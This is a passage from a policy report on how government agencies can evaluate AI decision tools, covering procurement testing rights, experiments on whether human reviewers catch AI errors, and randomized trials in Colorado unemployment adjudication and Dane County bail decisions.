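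Federal purchasing rules already let the government inspect what it buys. Agencies may request and test a prototype of an unproven product before committing to a full purchase, and contractors must keep evidence that what they supply meets the contract's quality requirements. For AI, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-22, also requires agencies to test proposed products, on government systems where possible, and to write contracts that allow regular monitoring and evaluation afterwards. A contract can't stop an agency from sharing a vendor's test results internally. Ho, Martin and Tagal want the budget office to clarify that this includes sharing them with outside evaluators the agency has hired. They also propose that Congress and the budget office declare "no testing" clauses unenforceable in contracts for AI that affects people's rights or safety.

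None of this directly protects the state agency that decides the aide's claim. Many states model their purchasing rules on the federal ones, but Ho and colleagues find the state rules less explicit about testing. California requires an evaluation after an IT services contract worth more than $500,000, but the form consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the contractor finished on time and within budget.

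A state agency should therefore write the rights it needs into the contract. It needs permission to test the tool on its own secret questions before signing and after every update, and to show outsiders the results. It also needs a record of what the tool recommended in each case to run a hold-out properly. The federal memorandum encourages agencies to make vendors restore the previous version if an update performs worse, and a state could ask for the same.

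The agency should also decide what to measure before it sees any results. The Department of Homeland Security reported that its software for picking out suspicious travelers and cargo had beaten all its targets, which included the share of time the system was running and the value of the narcotics it helped find. None of the targets measured accuracy or false positives. An outside evaluator would have less reason to choose such flattering measures, provided the vendor doesn't control the evaluator's pay. Ho, Martin and Tagal cite experimental evidence from India, where independent auditors reported more truthfully on polluting firms.

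### From a test to a pilot

Agencies have begun to get practical advice on combining these methods. Stanford HAI's *Regulation, Policy, Governance* page lists a November 2026 brief by Danielle Sutton, Vera Lummis and Ho, *A Blueprint for Evaluating AI in Public Administration*, which covers tools for high-stakes public services. In 2025, Ho and colleagues set out a procedure for chatbots that begins before the agency has chosen a product.

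The agency first measures how many people call its call center, what they ask, how long the calls take, how satisfied callers are, and how often staff give correct answers. It then looks for a tool that addresses the biggest weakness. If most callers only want to know the status of their claim, a simple status page may be a better purchase than a chatbot.

Next, the agency tries the tool on a small, representative group of users. It records what they ask and how long each chat takes, and has someone check a random sample of the answers. It also keeps measuring the call center, because comparing the two can mislead. Suppose 15,000 people a month have questions but only 10,000 call. If the chatbot serves the other 5,000, the number of calls won't fall, but the agency will be helping 50% more people. People may also save their hardest questions for staff, which would make the chatbot look more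 accurate than it is. So the agency has to compare answers to similar questions, and ideally check whether more people complete their applications or win their appeals.

### What happens after the test

Even a good score on a realistic test doesn't show that a tool will improve an agency's work. Ho, Martin and Tagal point out that a benchmark has no control group, so it can't measure what changes when people start using the software. In an experiment by the UK's Behavioural Insights Team, people with a chatbot took slightly longer to find information. But the task felt easier to them and their trust in AI increased, so a user survey alone would have made the chatbot look like an improvement.

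Officials may also use a tool in ways its designers didn't expect. In 2021, Connecticut introduced software to prepare food assistance renewals by checking for changes in the household's application. The average time to a decision went up, even though the software mostly handled the simplest cases. Georgia saw a similar effect with its own version. Delays in hearing back from claimants could account for some of the increase, but officials also reported that poorly trained workers distrusted the software and repeated its work. Some workers thought its notes came from a colleague who was avoiding work. Using a test set, officials could have found out whether the software compared the forms correctly, but not that staff would repeat the comparison.

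The cases can also change. The projected error rate of Wisconsin's tool for removing holds on claims ranged from 5.5 percent in one week to 26.8 percent in another, and the agency tested the tool only during design. Those projections are hard to compare with official error rates, but the range alone is a reason not to rely on one test.

Time pressure is even harder to include in a test set. Nevada ran dozens of tests on transcripts of unemployment appeals before agreeing to a $1 million contract with Google for software that recommends a decision. Officials stressed that a person would review every case, but they also expected each decision to take five minutes instead of several hours. The transcripts could help the state judge the quality of the recommendations, but not whether a referee with a backlog and five minutes per case would notice a bad one.

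## Controlled experiments on whether reviewers catch errors

Nevada could have tested whether its referees catch errors by giving them some of those transcripts with recommendations attached, a few deliberately wrong, and five minutes for each. Researchers run experiments like this, usually with volunteers instead of officials. Green relied on such experiments when he argued that people can't correct the software's flaws. Newer experiments support much of his argument, but the results depend heavily on how good people are at the task without help.

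### How the experiments work

The standard design resembles an agency's test with planted errors. Participants judge cases with known answers, and the researcher chooses which recommendations are wrong, so she can measure both the detection rate and the false override rate.

Other participants judge the same cases without a recommendation. Suppose 40 percent of people deny the aide's claim after seeing a wrong "deny, voluntary quit." If 35 percent of those who read only the file also deny it, the recommendation misled few people and the claim is hard to judge. If only 5 percent of them deny it, the recommendation caused most of the mistakes.

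Human factors research separates errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the software did not flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that look for security flaws, summarizes this work. Participants in the experiments below get a suggestion for every case, so the experiments mostly measure errors of commission. An agency can learn little from them about an adjudicator who overlooks an altered pay stub because the fraud tool raised no flag.

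### Adjusting a forecast

For *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) recruited 292 people in Switzerland, just over half of them students at the technical university ETH Zurich. Each participant predicted how 20 American high school students had ranked in a national math test. For each student, participants saw nine facts, such as the family's socioeconomic status and the student's favorite subject.

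The researchers randomly assigned 108 participants to submit a prediction unchanged as their answer and 184 to a group that could adjust it first. Participants then chose whether to receive the prediction from a statistical model or from another person. The two predictions were nearly identical, and the researchers told everyone that both sources missed the true rank by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

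People who could adjust the model's predictions chose to use it about 73 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for people who couldn't, and were more confident in their answers. But their answers were slightly less accurate, off by an average of 18.0 percentiles instead of 17.4. They changed 63 percent of the predictions, so they weren't simply accepting them, but they chose poorly which ones to change. They adjusted 64 percent of the predictions with smaller errors and only 60 percent of those that were off by 26 percentiles or more. They also made smaller adjustments to the worst predictions.

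Sele and Chugunova conclude that the reviewers failed as an "emergency brake." They did fail, but they had little chance to succeed because they saw the same nine facts as the model. Nothing in the profile showed when a student had done far better than it suggested. By contrast, an adjudicator who finds the aide's letter about the assault has evidence that the recommendation is wrong. The experiment is therefore a better guide to risk scores than to most benefit decisions. The loss of accuracy was also small, about 3 percent of the average error. For an agency, the more worrying result may be that the option to intervene raised people's confidence even though their interventions made accuracy slightly worse.

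### Caseworkers and a chatbot with planted mistakes

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the recent experiment closest to a benefits office. It tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for public programs but don't decide claims. They averaged about four years of experience, but they often cover a dozen or more programs, so they know less about each than a state's eligibility staff do.

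Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food assistance in California. One question described an older client who wanted to deduct the cost of traveling to a medical appointment. The rules allow this deduction for older clients but not for younger clients without a disability. The researchers drew the topics from errors that quality reviewers had found in real cases, and two experts confirmed each answer.

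Thirty-one caseworkers worked unaided, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers had set these suggestions in advance to control how many of the 45 were wrong, from none for some caseworkers to 21 for others.

| Accuracy of the chatbot's suggestions | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57.1% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73.2% |
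| 96–100% | 51 | 76.3% |

Even the less accurate chatbots helped caseworkers on average, but every version was more accurate than the unaided caseworkers. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a tool is less accurate than an agency's staff.

Caseworkers with the best chatbots would have scored about 96 percent or more by copying every suggestion. They scored 76.3 percent, so they must have rejected a right suggestion and given a wrong answer on roughly a fifth of the questions. This was clearest on the hard questions. Unaided caseworkers got 22 percent of those right, and caseworkers whose chatbot made no mistakes got 65 percent right, which means the latter group had a false override rate of 35 percent. Gosciak and colleagues call this pattern the "AI underreliance plateau." Caseworkers began to fall behind their chatbot once it was right about 80 percent of the time, and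 the real chatbot that inspired the study answered 85 percent of the questions correctly.

The same caseworkers also trusted the chatbot when they shouldn't have. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds compared with the unaided group, so they corrected at most about a third of the wrong suggestions.

The researchers asked participants not to look anything up, which probably made wrong suggestions harder to catch than they would be at work, where a caseworker can open the policy manual. More than a third of the participants also failed an attention check. The researchers kept them in the main analysis because distraction is part of the job, and excluding them did not change the direction of the results.

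A test that puts a suggestion beside every question also can't show whether people will keep using a chatbot. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles alongside a randomized trial, and notes that caseworkers' use of the chatbot tended to decline.

### Biased software and biased reviewers

Legislators also count on reviewers to stop discrimination, which is harder to spot than a misread rule because each decision may look reasonable on its own. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether reviewers do stop it in an experiment for the European Commission's research service with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

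The researchers had 528 members of the public do timed addition and play a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people, and earned more if the people they chose did well. About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both, and favored men and, less strongly, Germans.

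The researchers told participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how much an applicant's gender had raised or lowered the grade. Participants still followed the generic model as much as the fair one. Neither model influenced them strongly, since they chose an applicant only about 55 percent of the time even when the model graded that applicant two points higher.

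Without the software, the professionals favored women and Germans. With the fair model, they still favored Germans but no longer favored women. With the generic model, they favored men and Germans, although they knew what the software was doing.

Financial incentives may explain part of this. Participants earned more by picking good performers, and the generic model was the more accurate of the two, at 92 percent against 85 percent in the lending task. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they represented their employer's perspective and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. Incentives could have a similar effect at a benefits agency that rewards adjudicators for closing cases quickly.

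EU Policy Lab (2025), which announced the findings for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment clearly supports the first claim, but the second is less certain because Gaudeul and colleagues don't report how much the generic model would have discriminated on its own. Participants departed from its advice so often that they may have weakened its bias without removing it.

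Reviewers can also be selective, accepting advice when it matches what they already believe. In survey experiments in the Netherlands, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's, so the researchers found no automation bias. But participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

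*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that Green and Chen saw a similar pattern in a 2019 experiment on risk scores. Participants were more likely to follow the algorithm when it predicted high risk for a Black defendant or low risk for a white one. The hiring and lending experiment is more reassuring on this point, because participants' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with a model as without one.

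If reviewers are selective in this way, an agency's overall detection rate can look acceptable even though they miss wrong denials of minority claimants. To detect this, the agency would have to plant enough errors in each group's files to calculate a separate rate for each group.

### When people and software do better together

Single experiments differ so much in task and participants that an agency could find one to support almost any policy. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. To compare tasks with different scoring, the paper expressed differences in performance in standard deviations, a unit based on how much individual scores vary.

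On average, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The average combines opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI was better, adding people made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own. One set of experiments shows this contrast clearly because the researchers changed only the task, keeping the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same.

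| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was wrong 27 percent of the time on both the bird task and the hotel review task. When people worked with the AI, the error rate fell to 10 percent for birds and rose to 31 percent for hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust themselves over the AI, but they can't confirm this with their data.

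This gives an agency another reason to measure its human baseline. If adjudicators are better than the tool at deciding claims from people who quit, they will probably also be useful reviewers of its recommendations on those claims. When an agency buys a tool because it is more accurate than the staff, human review tends to make decisions less accurate than the tool's alone, although staff still do better with the tool than without it. An agency that must leave the final decision to a person may reasonably accept this loss of accuracy, but it can't claim that the person is there to improve on the software.

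The type of task also mattered. Human-AI combinations showed a loss in performance when people chose among fixed options, such as "pay" or "deny." They seemed to do better when people produced open-ended work, such as text or images, but the average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Drafting fact-finding questions is open-ended, yet Colorado's adjudicators did no better at it with the tool than without, so the type of task is a weak guide to how a particular product will perform.

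Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a second analysis, in *AutoAnalysis*, that covered only generative AI. It pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35, similar to the first analysis.

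AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this second analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The exact figures may change, but errors in the process are unlikely to have reproduced the earlier pattern. The experiments have a more basic weakness, because only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a measurement of the AI working alone. The rest, more than nine in ten, could show that a tool helped its users, but not whether people using the tool did better than the tool by itself.

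### What might raise the detection rate

Explanations are the most popular remedy, and regulators often ask for them. In the 2024 analysis, adding an explanation made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people improved more over working alone when the AI's output came with an explanation. These findings needn't conflict, because an explanation that persuades people to follow a tool will raise their scores if the tool is usually right, but may persuade them just as well when it is wrong.

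*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem from scratch. If so, "deny, voluntary quit" should come with a link to the sentence it depends on in the employer's reply. The adjudicator can read that sentence in seconds and see that it conflicts with the aide's statement. A list of the factors that raised the score, like the one the professionals in the hiring experiment had, would give him nothing to check.

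Displaying the software's confidence made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis either. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers put less effort into explanations and confidence displays and more into dividing the work between people and AI. Only three experiments in their analysis had divided it, too few for a firm result, but in the 2026 analysis dividing the work was associated with better performance. Neither analysis shows that the division causes the improvement, because the experiments that used it may have differed in other ways. An unemployment agency could divide the work by having software check the aide's earnings and leaving the reason she quit entirely to the adjudicator.

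Another idea is to make reviewers decide before they see the software's answer. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people in Spain, who read witness statements and judged whether three defendants had a high, medium or low probability of guilt. A supposed AI system assessed the first two cases correctly. In the third, its assessment contradicted all the witness statements. About half the participants gave their own judgment first, and the rest saw the AI's assessment first.

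In the third case, 66 percent of those who judged first gave the right answer, compared with 37 percent of those who judged after seeing the wrong assessment. The first group then saw the assessment too, and only 43 percent of them chose the right answer when they could confirm or change it. That was not reliably better than the 34 percent of the other group who were right at the same step. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had much the same result, in that deciding first improved people's own judgments but seeing the wrong answer afterwards undid the benefit.

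With about 75 people in each group, the first experiment could have missed a final benefit of as much as 25 percentage points, so it is inconclusive. Agudo and colleagues also describe two experiments with better results. In Green and Chen's, people forecasting whether defendants would miss court or be arrested were most accurate when they made their own forecast before seeing the algorithm's and could then revise it. In Buçinca and colleagues', people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a meal. Those who chose before seeing a wrong suggestion were less likely to adopt it, though some still did.

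The Spanish experiment also shows how misleading an override rate can be. Only 17 percent of participants accepted the AI's wrong assessment, so the override rate would have looked excellent. But just 39 percent moved to the right answer. About 45 percent settled on "medium," perhaps because they had two conflicting sources and didn't want to dismiss either. An adjudicator who has to pay or deny a claim has no middle option, and we can't know from the experiment which of the two those participants would have chosen.

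Having adjudicators decide before they see the software's output also loses the agency most of the time it hoped to save, because they must first read the whole file and reach a conclusion themselves. Agudo and colleagues propose going further. People would make the decisions, software would warn them of possible mistakes, and a third person would settle disagreements. The Social Security Administration's Insight program, which checks judges' draft decisions, already works roughly like the first two steps. This approach may appeal to an agency that wants better decisions, but it will not appeal to one that wants to clear a backlog with fewer staff.

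A cheaper measure is to make correcting the software as easy as agreeing with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when this took extra effort, and when they held favorable views of AI. Many agencies would naturally make rejecting a recommendation harder than approving it, by requiring a written justification to reject but only one click to approve. Requiring a reason for both would remove the difference in effort, though it would slow down every case. The report also discusses making users think slowly and deliberately.

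The evidence on training is weaker. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) finds less automation bias in a US Military Academy group than in the general public, and attributes the difference to training in decision-making and AI. But people were not randomly assigned to the academy, and cadets differ from the public in many ways besides their training. The paper also cautions that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion. An agency that trains adjudicators to question its software should therefore measure both how often they catch errors and how often they override correct outputs, because the training may increase both.

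Another common proposal is to hold reviewers responsible for the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, but does not estimate how much an agency could gain. The professionals in the hiring experiment wanted guidance on when to override the model, and wanted to find out afterwards whether their decisions had been right.

### From a short test to a full caseload

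Many participants in this research had no reason to care about the answers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) looked at 13 studies that tested for automation bias, nine of which found it. Several of the nine paid online workers to judge unfamiliar matters, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The four studies that found no automation bias all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three of the nine also did this, and they found much less automation bias.

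That is a good reason not to apply results from online workers directly to adjudicators, but professionals can be misled too. Wrong suggestions misled the Los Angeles caseworkers even on easy questions close to their own work. The 2024 analysis found no significant difference between types of participant, while in the 2026 analysis online workers gained less from AI than other people did.

Experimenters also make the software wrong far more often than an agency would tolerate. In the Spanish experiments, the assessments were wrong in a third of cases. Researchers have little choice, because a participant who answers 45 questions with a tool that errs 8 percent of the time will see only three or four mistakes. Frequent errors, like planted ones, may make people more alert than usual. But bored volunteers may check less carefully than an adjudicator who knows that a family's income depends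 on the answer. These effects work in opposite directions, and nobody can tell from the experiments alone which is larger.

An adjudicator also uses the same tool for years. She may learn that it mishandles claims about unsafe workplaces and start checking those first, or she may see so many correct outputs that she stops reading. Participants in a single session have little time to do either. Sele and Chugunova deliberately gave no feedback, because officials often don't learn whether a decision was right. But an experiment that ends with the participant's answer leaves out the appeals that some claimants file. An appeal can correct a mistake the reviewer missed, and the reviewer sometimes learns about the mistake that way.

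The Los Angeles results can apply to newer models because Gosciak and colleagues set the accuracy of the suggestions themselves. An agency with a newer model can look up the row of the table that matches its tool's accuracy. This works only if the newer model's mistakes are no more convincing than the ones the caseworkers saw.

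## Randomized trials with working officials

Researchers have seldom tested decision tools by giving real case files to the officials who would use them and randomizing when the tool is available. Two US trials did this. In Colorado, unemployment adjudicators wrote questions about past claims with and without a language model. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge made bail decisions with and without a risk score.

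### Eight adjudicators and 200 past claims

Magesh and colleagues chose to work on fact-finding questions after watching Colorado's adjudicators. Many adjudicators kept their own questions in a spreadsheet. They would search for a suitable one, paste it into the case system and edit it to fit the claim. The researchers expected a language model to save time, prompt less experienced staff to ask about things they might otherwise miss, and reduce the rounds of questions.

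The agency required claim records to stay on its own secure system, so the researchers used a small version of Llama 3, an open model that could run there. They trained it on 46,000 examples based on questions from adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced. The model therefore imitated some of the agency's best staff, which made it harder for the tool to improve on good adjudicators.

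For the trial, the researchers drew 200 past claims from workers who, like the care home aide, had quit. They left out any claim that a participant had originally handled. Eight adjudicators drafted questions for ten claims a week, alternating between weeks with the model and weeks without it, and a random draw decided which came first. This let the researchers compare each person's drafts with and without the model. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the model and two without. One adjudicator was promoted partway through and did not finish, so the trial produced 788 drafts instead of 800.

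Six people from the agency's quality-assurance team and senior management then judged the drafts. They saw a claim with two sets of questions side by side, without knowing who or what had written them, and rated on a five-point scale which set they would rather send. They made 1,598 comparisons, some of which included questions from the model alone or the questions the agency had sent when it first handled the claim. The researchers didn't have to define a good question this way, but the draft a reviewer preferred could still be poor.

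### Popular, but no faster or better

All eight adjudicators found the model useful, and six said they would use it regularly. Half thought it saved them time, but on average the adjudicators finished a draft only 4 seconds sooner with it. The p-value was 0.8, meaning that if the model had no effect on drafting time, a difference of at least 4 seconds would still appear in about 80 percent of trials like this one. Adjudicators reported that the model helped them finish easy claims quickly, but that on complicated claims they spent the time it saved on editing its draft.

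The model also made the questionnaires longer. Adjudicators sent questions in 87 percent of claims with or without it, but when they did, they asked an average of 4.3 questions with the model and 3.8 without it. The longer questionnaires were not clearly better.

| Drafts compared | Comparisons | Reviewers' preference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with model or adjudicator alone | 750 | No clear preference | 0.37 |
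| Model alone or historical | 90 | Model 54%, historical 31% | 0.1 |
| Adjudicator alone or historical | 105 | Adjudicator 56%, historical 26% | 0.001 |
| Adjudicator with model or model alone | 202 | Strongly for adjudicator with model | Below 0.001 |

The last row is encouraging for human review. Adjudicators sent the model's draft unchanged only 22 percent of the time and discarded it 1 percent of the time, and their edits improved the questions. But reviewers preferred drafts that adjudicators wrote alone to the model's, and the model did not measurably improve the adjudicators' work.

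### The trouble with a historical baseline

Colorado had adjudicators work unaided in some weeks. Without those weeks, its only evidence would have been the model's 54-to-31 lead over the state's old questions and the adjudicators' praise, which together made a good case for buying the tool.

In the weeks without the model, adjudicators beat the historical drafts by 30 percentage points, compared with 23 for the model, which shows the problem with judging the model against those drafts. The evidence for the adjudicators' improvement is also stronger. Magesh and colleagues describe the model as significantly better than the historical questionnaires, but the p-value is 0.1, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

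They offer three explanations for why unaided adjudicators did so well:

- The participants may have been more expert than the staff who originally handled the claims.
- They had no backlog, and the trial software showed them the relevant facts in one place.
- They may have taken more care because they knew they were in a trial, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect.

The trial can't separate these explanations, which have different implications for the agency. If the convenient display made the difference, Colorado could improve its questions by redesigning a screen. If the adjudicators did well because they had time, the agency might get the same benefit by hiring more staff, or the model might be useful when staff are rushed.

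Magesh and colleagues favor that last possibility. They argue that the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions, and so would probably help during a surge in claims, when agencies hire many inexperienced people. The argument is partly convincing, because a backlog doesn't make the model's drafts worse. But reviewers preferred the unaided adjudicators' drafts to the model's, so "about as well" is generous. A rushed adjudicator might also send the model's draft without the editing that improved it. To find out what happens under pressure, an agency would have to switch the tool off at random during ordinary work, as Engstrom and Ho propose.

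Historical records are useful for finding where an agency's work is weak, but they make a poor control group because the people, workload and software can all differ from those in the trial.

### Two adjudicators who improved

The average may hide a benefit for some staff. Two adjudicators said the model often helped them find topics they would have missed. They asked 1.1 more questions on average when they used it, and reviewers strongly preferred their assisted drafts to their unassisted ones. Their drafts were worse than those of the five colleagues in the comparison when they worked without the model, but the gap disappeared when they used it. If this holds more widely, the aide's chance of being asked what made her feel unsafe would depend less on which adjudicator receives her file.

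Two people are too few to establish that. The researchers also grouped the adjudicators by their answers to a survey after they had used the tool, and there are many ways to divide eight people into groups. Magesh and colleagues suggest the tool may help less experienced staff, but the survey question was about finding topics, and the participants were relatively experienced as a group. A trial with newly hired adjudicators would be a better test.

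The agency chose participants according to their interest, their availability and their managers' views, so they were not a random sample either. Because the claims were old, nobody sent out the new questions. The trial measured whether experts liked the questions, but it could not show whether the aide would have answered them fully, waited less or received the right decision.

### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

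In Dane County, the decisions affected real defendants. After an arrest there, a judge decides whether to release the defendant on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to require cash bail. The judge may see the Public Safety Assessment, which uses the defendant's age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to score three risks: missing a court date, being arrested again, and being arrested again for a violent crime. A formula combines the scores with other information, such as the county's resources, and recommends a signature bond or cash bail.

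The trial ran for two and a half years, and half of the eligible defendants had an assessment at their first hearing (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* says that court commissioners used the assessment and did not have to follow it. Magesh and colleagues point out that the trial covered only one judge.

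In 2025, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The counts below come from Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

| Judge's decision | Score withheld (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
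| Signature bond, despite a recommendation of cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail, despite a recommendation of a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge agreed with the recommendation in 70 percent of cases without seeing it. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points and barely changed the share of defendants who had to post cash bail. If the court had looked only at cases where the judge saw the recommendation, it would have found 75.5 percent agreement but could not have told how much of that was due to seeing it.

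### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

The researchers defined a correct decision by what the defendant would do on a signature bond. They could observe this for defendants who received one, but not for those who had to post cash bail, so they had to account for these selective labels when judging whether the decisions were right.

Random assignment gets around the problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants and the judge gives signature bonds to 750 of them. Without the score, 190 of the 750 are arrested again and 560 aren't. With the score, 170 are arrested again and 580 aren't. Because defendants were assigned at random, each group should contain about the same number of people who would avoid a new arrest on a signature bond. In the group with the score, 20 more of those people received one, so 20 fewer must have had to post cash bail unnecessarily. The score also prevented 20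 mistaken signature bonds, so the researchers can count 40 fewer errors without knowing the total number in either group.

In general, if *c* is the share of defendants who correctly receive a signature bond and *u* is the share who unnecessarily have to post cash bail, then *c* + *u* is the same in both groups, apart from chance. Therefore:

*u*(with score) − *u*(without score) = *c*(without score) − *c*(with score)

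The researchers can observe both terms on the right. The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision, which would be false if a judge told a defendant about the score and that changed the defendant's behavior. It also assumes that seeing the score in some cases doesn't change how the judge decides others. The researchers used only first arrests to make the second assumption more credible, and earlier tests gave results consistent with it. But a judge who sees hundreds of scores could learn which defendants tend to score high, and the trial would then underestimate the score's effect.

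The formula never decided a case alone in the trial, but the researchers knew its recommendation in every case. Only cases in which the judge's decision differed from that recommendation affect the comparison. If the judge chose a signature bond when the formula recommended cash bail, the defendant's later record showed which was right. About 8 percent of all defendants had to post cash bail although the formula recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows how they would have behaved with a signature bond. The researchers therefore calculated the lowest and highest difference in errors that the data allowed.

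### The judge, the score and the two together

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference between the judge's error rates with and without the score, whether they counted unnecessary cash bail, signature bonds followed by a new arrest, or both. A moderate benefit or harm is still possible, although they call the estimates relatively precise. If about a quarter of the defendants with signature bonds were arrested again, a simple comparison of the two groups would have a margin of error of roughly 7 percentage points for total errors. The researchers adjusted for differences between cases, which could narrow that margin somewhat.

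The formula alone would have required unnecessary cash bail much more often than the judge did. For new arrests, the judge was clearly preferable if unnecessary cash bail counted as at least 1.78 times as harmful as a signature bond followed by a new arrest. At lower ratios the results were inconclusive, but no ratio the researchers tried favored the formula. In the 2024 version, Ben-Michael and colleagues also report that the formula would have made significantly more total errors than the judge when the outcome was a missed court date or a new arrest for a violent crime.

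This result depends partly on where the county set its cutoff. The formula recommended cash bail for 36 percent of defendants, while the judge required it for about 25 percent. A more lenient cutoff would have reduced unnecessary cash bail but probably led to more new arrests. The researchers also gave an open language model, Llama 3, the same information about each defendant, and its recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions.

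The pooled laboratory experiments in the last section suggest that people who are better than a tool at a task should do even better with its help. But the Dane County judge did not measurably improve. She may already have known most of the information in the score, because it draws on age and criminal history. The researchers calculated that the court should show the recommendation only for defendants with high scores on all three risks. Even this policy would have reduced errors by only about 1 percentage point.

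The 1,891 cases are about 40 percent of those in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present their results as an illustration of the method. A court deciding whether to use the score should also consult the final report to the county, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024). *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

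### Diaries and surveys in the UK

The Evaluation Task Force's *New Guidance for Evaluating the Impact of AI Tools* introduces an annex to the Magenta Book, the UK government's evaluation handbook. The annex advocates randomized trials of this kind for new AI products, to measure both wanted and unwanted effects. It covers a tool's impact on decisions and outcomes but leaves the tool's accuracy and safety to digital specialists. This division is sensible, but a department that follows it could fail to measure its reviewers' detection rate.

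The Department for Business and Trade has relied more on what users report. Chivite-Matthews, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions*, describe its plans to evaluate two general office assistants. Between October and December 2024, a sample of staff had licenses for Microsoft's M365 Copilot. For one week they kept diaries of what they used it for, how much time they saved or lost, and how good the results were. The department planned to follow the diaries with interviews, a cost-benefit analysis, and exercises in which evaluators would watch staff do the same task with and without the tool. For Redbox, which was developed inside government, it planned a diary and surveys before and after staff received access.

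Chivite-Matthews and colleagues say evaluators should ask, among other questions, "Can we identify a robust comparison group?" The observed tasks could provide a comparison, although someone who does the same task twice will probably be quicker the second time. Diaries and surveys can't provide one, so if Colorado had relied on them, it would have learned that half of its adjudicators reported saving time, but not that the average saving was 4 seconds.

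Diaries are more defensible for an office assistant than for a decision tool. Someone who uses Copilot to draft an email can usually tell whether the draft is good. An adjudicator who accepts a wrong recommendation of "deny, voluntary quit" will record in her diary that the tool saved her an hour, because she doesn't know the recommendation was wrong.

### What trials add, and why they are rare

Both US trials provided the human baseline for a real office, at least for the officials who took part. Laboratory experiments on volunteers can't do this. The trials also showed effects that an agency would have had trouble predicting, such as the time adjudicators spent editing drafts. In Dane County, the researchers could follow what happened to defendants afterwards, which is impossible in an experiment on paper cases.

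But neither trial measured a detection rate. Colorado's reviewers compared questions without deciding which were right or wrong. The method used in Dane County gives the difference in total errors but doesn't identify every case in which the recommendation was wrong. A court can't plant mistakes as a laboratory can, because that would mean showing false risk scores to a judge who is about to decide whether someone must post bail. To measure a detection rate, an agency would still need to plant errors in closed files.

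Trials also take a lot of staff time, which agencies with backlogs don't have. The six reviewers in Colorado made an average of 266 comparisons each, and the adjudicators' work on old claims took time away from new ones. Magesh and colleagues chose the state because it had a secure computing system and leaders willing to release staff for the experiment, a combination they describe as unusual. In a footnote, they suggest that eight participants may not be a small number for an evaluation inside a government agency.

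An agency that only wants speed has no reason to pay for months of blind review, and vendors do little to encourage such reviews. Their demonstrations during the Colorado project focused almost entirely on their products' speed, without similar attention to the quality of decisions.

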